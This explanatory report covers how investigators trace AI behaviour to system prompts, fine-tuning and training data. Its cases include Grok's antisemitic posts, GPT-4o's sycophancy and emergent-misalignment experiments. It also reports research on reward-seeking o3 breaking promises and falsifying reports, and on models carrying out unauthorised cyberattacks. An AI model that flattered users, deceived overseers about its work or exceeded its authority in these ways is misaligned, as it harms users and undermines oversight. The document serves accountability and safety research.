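To find out which text mattered, an investigator can resend the exact text from the log of the translator's conversation to the same version of the model. If the assistant searched the bank's website, the investigator has to reuse the logged results because the website may have changed since. Replies vary at random, so the investigator sends the text many times and counts the replies that advise against applying, then deletes one line and repeats the test. Researchers call this an ablation. The figures below are invented.

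| Text sent to the model | Replies advising against applying, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The complete logged text | 148 |
| Without "Do not encourage applications that are likely to fail" | 14 |
| Without "Keep answers under 60 words" | 102 |
| Without "Be warm and professional" | 143 |
| Without the retrieved page of lending criteria | 171 |

The first deleted line is clearly the main cause. The word limit also contributes, perhaps because it leaves no room to mention that the bank accepts two years of accounts. The advice gets worse without the page of lending criteria, so that page was helping.

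The small change from deleting "Be warm and professional" could easily be chance. For two versions with n replies each and rates p₁ and p₂, the typical random error in the difference is:

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

If both rates are about 0.74 and n is 200, the standard error of the difference is 0.044. The investigator should take a difference seriously only if it is at least about twice that, or nine percentage points. With ten replies per version, the threshold would be 39 points. Even with 200, about two harmless lines in a 40-line prompt would pass the threshold by chance, so the investigator should test any suspect line again on fresh replies.

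An investigator who removes lines one at a time will miss a cause if another line has the same effect, so they should also test each line as the only one in the prompt.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI says it used this method after its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began praising Hitler. The company had already blamed the system prompt for two earlier incidents. In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder attributed this to an employee's unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

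The second incident was the burst of replies about South Africa in May. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported that the person, whom xAI did not name, had got around its review process for prompt changes. The company promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and record each change to it.

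xAI blamed the same edit when Grok questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. That is harder to accept without more evidence, because an instruction about one political topic does not obviously affect answers about another.

When Grok posted antisemitic replies on 8 July and called itself "MechaHitler", outsiders could look in the published prompt for a cause. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had just told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. PolitiFact pointed to the same instructions. xAI removed the published directive that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

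Three days later, xAI blamed different lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code had accidentally added old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines as the main causes: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering; and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to set aside its values to please users and to repeat hateful views already in a thread.

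This explanation helps decide who was responsible. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether the posts came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. Musk had said Grok was too compliant with users' prompts. But if xAI's account is right, the instructions made Grok that compliant, so the users' provocation does not excuse the company.

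### What outsiders could confirm

The timing fits xAI's explanation. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. on 8 July in California and 6 p.m. on the East Coast, and Engadget reported that Grok's replies stopped that evening. But outsiders could not check whether the old instructions had arrived with the update, or whether they did more harm than the published ones. xAI gave no rates, test conversations or number of runs. Anyone repeating the test would also need the exact wording of the instructions, but xAI quoted one of them in two ways. In the copy posted by Willison (2025), the list of instructions xAI blamed has "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", but the discussion below it has "follow the tone and context".

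The New York Times tested Grok with system prompts that xAI had published. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions under prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt, but said under the 6 July prompt that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

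By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers. These results are good evidence that the published prompts affected Grok's politics, though not always in the direction xAI wanted. They can't explain the MechaHitler posts, because xAI blamed lines that were not in the published prompt, and the reporters' questions did not come from hostile threads on X.

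Investigators should read a model's instructions rather than rely on the model's account of them. The new Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts before answering some political questions when the news agency AFP tested it that July, but it denied having instructions to do so. The denial could have been true. xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, involved no such instruction: Grok 4 had no opinion of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI also found that when someone asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The retrieved text was part of the cause in that case, and an investigator who read only the system prompt would have missed it.

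### A word limit that made a programming assistant worse

Anthropic gave a fuller account of a similar investigation in April 2026, after users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing beforehand had found no harm. Staff later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the limit had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

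A small effect like this is easy to miss. The bank's investigator would need about 1,700 replies per version, instead of 200, to detect a drop of three percentage points. A bank that tested its prompt only on customers with permanent jobs would also miss the bad advice.

Comparing system prompts would not have revealed the other two changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, which made it forgetful. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately.

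### What the US government asks for when it buys a model

American federal agencies also look at system prompts as customers. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), tells them to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can be open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order tells officials to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data "where practicable".

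The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned this into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires an agency to always ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and summary documents about the model, system or data. The agency can also ask for the system prompt, details of training and the results of bias tests if it decides that its planned use calls for more information. It can ask a reseller what prompts, filters or fine-tuning the reseller has added, but OMB acknowledges that what a reseller can provide depends on the developer's cooperation. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them, and they are not binding for national security systems.

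Starting with documents fits the necessity test. But the order's first example of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures because, according to the order, "it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If training was the cause, the system prompt might look neutral, and the agency would learn more from the evaluations.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since moved towards testing what models do. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the March draft of its new contract clause required "commercial efforts" to comply with "unbiased AI principles", and that the June draft removed that qualification. TheGSA then removed most references to the principles from the final clause, which took effect on 19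 October 2026, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to give accurate and objective answers.

The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers worse. An edit like the one to Grok in May could count, but the July incident lasted only 16 hours, so a report on the seventh day would mainly help investigators. The clause could still change, because a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

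### Keeping a log for the regulator

A published prompt is a weak basis for an investigation, partly because prompts change often. In about ten days in July 2025, xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect, withdrew the instruction, issued new ones and then restored an earlier prompt. The date of the first change is uncertain. Fortune's source put it on 7 July, while The Decoder reports the instruction was in place by 6 July. An investigator examining a reply from that weekend would need to know which date is right.

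Publishing a prompt can also harm the firm. If the bank publishes a prompt that lists the answers that trigger a fraud check, fraudsters will learn to avoid them. A prompt can also be commercially valuable. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* describes an Anthropic design product as a system prompt of 30,240 characters, 55 tools and a second AI agent that checks the work, all running on a model that anyone can pay to use. If so, a competitor with the text could copy much of the product. But the description comes from a user who recorded the data exchanged in one session, so keeping the prompt unpublished had only partly protected it.

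Keeping a log for the regulator avoids most of these problems. The provider and the bank would each save a dated copy of their instructions and settings whenever they changed them, and a regulator could see the copies without making them public. Storage would cost little, because even if a firm changed a 30,240-character prompt every day, a year of versions would take up about 11 megabytes, no more than a few photographs. Conversations and retrieved documents need far more space and contain personal data, so a firm might delete them after a fixed period unless someone has complained.

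The log has to record the text the model actually received. In July, a log of Grok's official prompt file would have missed the old instructions, because they came from other code. The regulator would also need a way to verify that the firm had not altered the log or left anything out.

Even a perfect log can explain a model's behaviour only when changing the logged text would change the behaviour. xAI added a line telling Grok 4 not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs, but also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If the bank's assistant discourages the translator under every prompt in the log, the investigator has to ask how the provider trained the model.

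## Explaining behaviour by fine-tuning choices

A habit that appears under every prompt may come from how the provider fine-tuned the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage, which the company calls post-training. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's answers.

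The provider chooses the example answers, what the reward signals measure, how much each signal counts and when to stop training. A signal may come from human raters, users who click a thumbs-up or another AI model that grades the answers. It can also reflect how well an answer follows written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × customers' ratings + w₃ × friendliness

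Suppose a customer describes a weak business plan and asks whether to borrow money for it. A frank answer scores 0.80 for accuracy and a flattering one scores 0.60. On each of the other two signals, the frank answer scores 0.50 and the flattering one 0.90.

| Weights | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy 80%, customers' ratings 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
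| Accuracy 80%, friendliness 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy 60%, customers' ratings 20%, friendliness 20% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins only when the provider adds both new signals. Separate tests of the two additions would find nothing wrong.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI suspects that this kind of interaction between changes caused GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one change added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

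Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was weak evidence, because a model trained partly to win users' approval is likely to win it.

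OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was a useful quick remedy even though OpenAI did not think the prompt had caused the problem. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

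For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements with real users, flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These figures suggest that a change in reward can reduce flattery, but they do not confirm that the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery in April, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

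Going back to the old model did not show which change had caused the sycophancy, because it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up ratings as part of how the company normally teaches its models, so an outsider would need the training records to see what was new in April.

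### Comparing saved versions and training again

Providers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The provider of the bank's model could send each checkpoint the same set of, say, 1,000 loan questions from self-employed customers.

| Saved version | Bad advice per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 60 |
| After the first round of reinforcement learning | 75 |
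| After the second round | 605 |
| Released model | 620 |

The bad advice began in the second round. If the provider introduced both a reward for caution and a new team of raters in that round, the comparison cannot show which one was responsible. The provider would have to repeat the round from the copy that preceded it, with one choice changed each time. If the finished model gives bad advice 615 times when the provider changes nothing, 600 times when it brings back the old raters, and 70 times when it leaves out the reward for caution, then the reward is the cause.

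Retraining with nothing changed is necessary because training is partly random. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained Llama-3.1-70B twice on the same flawed code, with a different random starting point each time. Only one run produced a statistically significant rise in harmful answers to unrelated questions. If a provider changes something, retrains once and sees the problem disappear, the improvement might be due to chance.

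Testing saved copies takes little computing power because the provider only has to generate answers. Retraining takes more, although starting from a saved copy avoids repeating the months of pre-training. Testing every combination of the three kinds of change that OpenAI named would take 2³ = 8 runs, and testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024, not counting repeats. A provider will normally test only the combinations it has reason to suspect.

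### How OpenAI traced a verbal habit

Good records can narrow down the possible causes of a behaviour without any retraining. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1. When the mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, staff found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

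The Nerdy personality's system prompt called for playful language, which might explain some of the goblins but not those that appeared without the prompt. Staff then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that contained neither word. The personality's reward signal scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

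OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt during training. The company thinks it also spread the habit by reusing some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

This is better evidence than OpenAI published about the flattery, because it connects one reward signal to the specific words and follows them through training. It would be even stronger if OpenAI had repeated the training without that signal and the mentions of goblins had not appeared. The company removed the signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. OpenAI therefore changed the prompt of its programming tool, Codex, to include an instruction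 against mentioning goblins.

### Training on bad code

Fine-tuning can also have much more serious effects outside the task it was meant to teach. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code with requests explaining that it was for teaching. This comparison suggests that the effect came from the flaws and how the examples presented them, rather than from training on code alone.

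The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to other subjects and to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also trained a reasoning model with two automated graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers produced broad misbehaviour, which is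 direct evidence that the choice of reward can cause it. The researchers found internal features that help produce this misbehaviour.

Later studies differ on how common the effect is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four models it tested less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The two results are compatible if, as Schreiber and Goldstein suggest, larger models are more vulnerable.

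Schreiber and Goldstein also showed that when training stops can matter as much as which examples are used. They tested versions of the models saved throughout a run of about 40 training steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8, before the broader misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven runs where that misbehaviour appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. When the training examples were reckless medical advice, which is much closer to the harms the researchers were testing for, misbehaviour appeared early in all 12 models, and no early stop avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

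A provider may believe it has repaired a model that fine-tuning made misbehave when it has only hidden the problem. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour after training on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar repair with financial advice, where the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

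Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a piece of Python code, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the same prompt still produced a rate of 22.3%. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards did not fully remove the effect. A regulator who tests a repaired model should therefore include questions that resemble the training data that caused the misalignment.

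*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes to Minder and colleagues an objection that applies to all of these experiments. Providers do not train commercial models on one narrow set of bad examples, so the results may exaggerate what happens in practice. Dubiński and colleagues tested somewhat more realistic mixtures, though these were still small and artificial. The experiments are good evidence that a fine-tuning choice can have distant effects, but regulators cannot learn from them how often this happens in products.

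### Measuring whether a model tries to please its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied the training of a commercial model. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes a model do whatever its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because a model that pursues reward acts the same as one that does what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

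The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on its abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on the reverse. The documents described both the grader and the leaders because a model that learned only about the grader might have assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

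Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The measure is the difference that the belief makes:

gap = P(broken promise | do(belief = grader rewards finishing)) − P(broken promise | do(belief = grader rewards honesty))

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
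| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents contained a lot about honesty and may have made every copy more honest. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. They separately fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four saved versions, 144 in total. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or invented EU laws. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

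To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The o3 result also comes from a single training run. Siding with the grader increased during that run, but we cannot tell which choice was responsible without a second run under a different grader.

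Other training experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a training choice. Højmark and colleagues tested a model that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks where it could earn rewards by altering the tests. The model's average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes training a large Claude model on 80 tasks that it could cheat at. The trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, while the starting model never did. The trained model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary checks could easily have missed the problem.

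This difficulty has already arisen in practice. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and Anthropic said in September that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage such behaviour.

### Who can be held responsible

A fine-tuning explanation names a decision that somebody made and can reverse, which helps an investigator assign responsibility. But the provider may have had no reason to expect the result. It is hard to blame anyone for failing to predict that rewarding playful language would make a model keep mentioning goblins. By contrast, OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, its Model Spec discouraged it, and some testers had doubts about the update, yet the company released it without testing for flattery. An investigator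 should therefore ask what the provider knew and what it chose to test, as well as which choice caused the harm.

The bank can see very little of this. If the provider still offers both the old and new models, the bank can send them the same questions to find out when the advice changed, but it cannot see the rewards or repeat the training. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the GPT-4o update said too little about what had changed. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that even customers who pay to fine-tune OpenAI's closed models do not get saved versions from the middle of the run.

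The provider holds nearly all the evidence about its own conduct. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document some of their training, but tracing a particular behaviour to a fine-tuning choice requires more specific records.

| Record | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Dated changes in each update, with the reasons and who approved them | Find who made the decision and what they expected |
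| Reward signals, their weights and the instructions to raters | See what the training encouraged |
| A sample of answers from training, with the score from each signal | Check whether one signal favoured the behaviour |
| Saved versions from the start and end of each stage | Date the behaviour and repeat a stage with one choice changed |
| Test results and testers' objections from before the release | Judge what the provider could have known |

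These records cost more to store than system prompts, but not much by a provider's standards. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Twenty saved versions would take up 4 terabytes, which would fit on a single hard disk. Repeating a stage of training exactly would also require that stage's data, settings and software.

The regulator could write the test questions itself, keep them secret until the day of the test, and watch the provider run them on each saved version. It could also ask an outside group to do more demanding work with the provider's help, as Apollo Research did with o3. As with prompt logs, the regulator would need some assurance that the saved versions were genuine and complete.

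The comparison should go back to the version from before any fine-tuning. That version continues text instead of answering questions, so Schreiber and Goldstein gave their models unfinished sentences to complete, which works both before and after fine-tuning. An investigator could try "The freelancer asked the bank for a loan, and the bank". If the earliest version already ends most such sentences with a refusal, but ends those about employees with an approval, the provider's rewards may have strengthened the association but did not create it. The association more likely came from the text the model first learned from.

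## Explaining behaviour by training data

People ask for three different things when they ask about a model's training data, and they often confuse them.

| Request | Who might make it about the bank's assistant | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of data did the provider use? | A supervisor who wonders whether the text covers self-employed people at all | A summary of the sources |
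| Did the provider use this particular item? | A journalist who once published an article about being refused a loan as a freelancer | A search of the data |
| Which items caused this output? | An investigator who wants to know where the bad advice came from | An experiment, or an estimate of its result |

Only the investigator is asking for an explanation. The journalist's article could be in the data and have had no effect on the advice.

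### Training again without the documents

The most direct way to find out whether a document caused an output is to retrain the model without that document. Testing every document this way takes one training run per document, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo-2-32B on 3.2 billion documents, according to Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) in *OLMoTrace*. Even researchers who work with small models can run few such tests. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining from scratch for only four test samples, on a training set of roughly 17,000 samples.

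Chance affects the result here, as it does when a provider repeats fine-tuning. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that two runs differ only in the documents removed. The comparison then applies to one specific model, which is what an investigator needs to explain this assistant's advice. A regulator deciding whether the provider should change its data for the next model would want an average over several random starts.

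As with the lines of a prompt, removing training documents one at a time misses an influence that many of them share. If thousands of stories describe lenders turning freelancers away, the provider would have to remove them all together to see their effect.

Finding the whole group is difficult too. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, and it learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts they thought the text supported well enough. They then deleted the sentences that supported the learned facts and trained a new model, which still learned all but 261 of them. Their search may have missed some wordings of the facts, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones.

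### Estimating a document's effect

Training data attribution tries to estimate the result of retraining without doing it. The best-known method, the influence function, gives each training document z a score for its effect on an output z′:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text improbable, and θ* is the trained model's weights. The gradient ∇L(θ*, z′) lists how much the loss on the output would change if each weight increased slightly, and ∇L(θ*, z) does the same for the training document. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the document's gradient into an estimate of how much each weight would change if the document counted for slightly less. The raised T means that we multiply the output's gradient by these estimated changes, entry by entry, and add up the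 results. A positive score means that removing the document would make the output less likely.

An invented model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the calculation. θ is the model's estimate of the chance that a lender refuses a freelancer. The model is trained on ten stories, eight about refusals (y = 1) and two about acceptances (y = 0), and its loss on each is (θ − y)². Training sets θ to the average of the y values, 0.8. The output to explain is a refusal, so y′ = 1.

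The gradient of the loss is 2(θ − y). That is −0.4 for the output and for each refusal story, and 1.6 for each acceptance story. The loss curves at a constant rate of 2, so H⁻¹ is ½. The scores are:

refusal story: −0.4 × ½ × −0.4 = 0.08

acceptance story: −0.4 × ½ × 1.6 = −0.32

Dividing a score by the number of stories, ten, gives the estimated change in the output's loss if the provider removes that story. With a model this small, retraining is easy:

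| Stories removed | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal | +0.008 | +0.009 |
| One acceptance | −0.032 | −0.028 |
| All eight refusals | +0.064 | +0.960 |

The estimates are close for single stories but far too low for the refusal stories as a group. The formula treats each removal as a very small change, but a model trained without any refusal stories would never predict a refusal. An investigator who added up the scores would badly underestimate the most plausible cause.

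The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to its minimum, but developers of large models usually stop earlier.

A supervisor may care more about a general tendency than about a single reply. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes how to replace the loss on one output with another measure of behaviour, such as the total loss over a set of test questions.

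### How close the estimates come

Researchers check these estimates by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model and recording its loss on the output. They repeat this with many other random selections, and the attribution method predicts the loss each time. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

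Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the influence of training data on an output exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. It scored 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, while older methods did no better than guessing. For each output, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as the training run itself. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to explain 500 outputs of a model with 92 million weights using less computation. The exact method scored 0.995 but needed 500 backward passes. Their best shortcut scored 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

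Both experiments covered only fine-tuning. A provider could repeat a fine-tuning stage a few times to explain one serious failure, but repeating months of pre-training would be much harder. The score is also limited as a test for investigators, because it measures how well a method predicts the effect of random removals. A method could score well and still misjudge the effect of removing every story about freelancers. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions got worse as they removed more data.

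For pre-training, Sindlinger and colleagues ran a different test in November 2026. They trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that those sentences had taught it. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores contained it. The best result was 86% for patterns such as "There are few cars" and 35% for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact named only half of it, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may have contributed indirectly, but the researchers warn that influence scores could lead to unwarranted blame.

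The models in the paper were tiny by commercial standards. The paper also cites work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, where documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 training documents ranked most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Tracing what a model learned to specific training documents can be harder when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. A popular method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when fifty did. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual words in the invented facts.

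Yu and colleagues found that only a few words in each document provided the evidence, and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. Counting only the highest-scoring words, and measuring the loss differently, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They still advise caution in copyright disputes and in deciding who deserves credit.

An investigator can use influence scores or a keyword search to choose a group of documents, then ask the provider to test that group on a small model. In a hypothetical example, the provider finds 40,000 stories about lenders refusing freelancers and trains three small models from scratch. Each model completes the sentence "The freelancer asked the bank for a loan, and the bank" 1,000 times.

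| Training data | Completions in which the bank refuses |
|---|---|
| Everything | 710 |
| Without the 40,000 stories | 420 |
| Without 40,000 other stories about loans | 700 |

The last row shows that removing just any 40,000 loan stories would not have the same effect. The large model may still behave differently, but this evidence is much stronger than a list of high-scoring documents.

### Matching an answer to its sources

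Liu and colleagues' tool, OLMoTrace, finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the most unusual ones and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found documents with the same words, so a user could check where the claim might have come from.

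Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer. A model may have learned the same fact from thousands of differently worded pages. Rewording also easily defeats exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on very short passages, but on those of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method.

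If the assistant discourages the translator in its own words, searching an index of the training data might find only stock phrases such as "two years of accounts". The index would be more useful to the journalist, who only wants to know whether the data includes her article. Most commercial providers do not publish their training data, so she would have to ask them to run the search.

### What California requires

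Since 1 January 2026, California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics listed in the act include the sources, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday explains in *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The EU AI Act also requires a public summary of training content.

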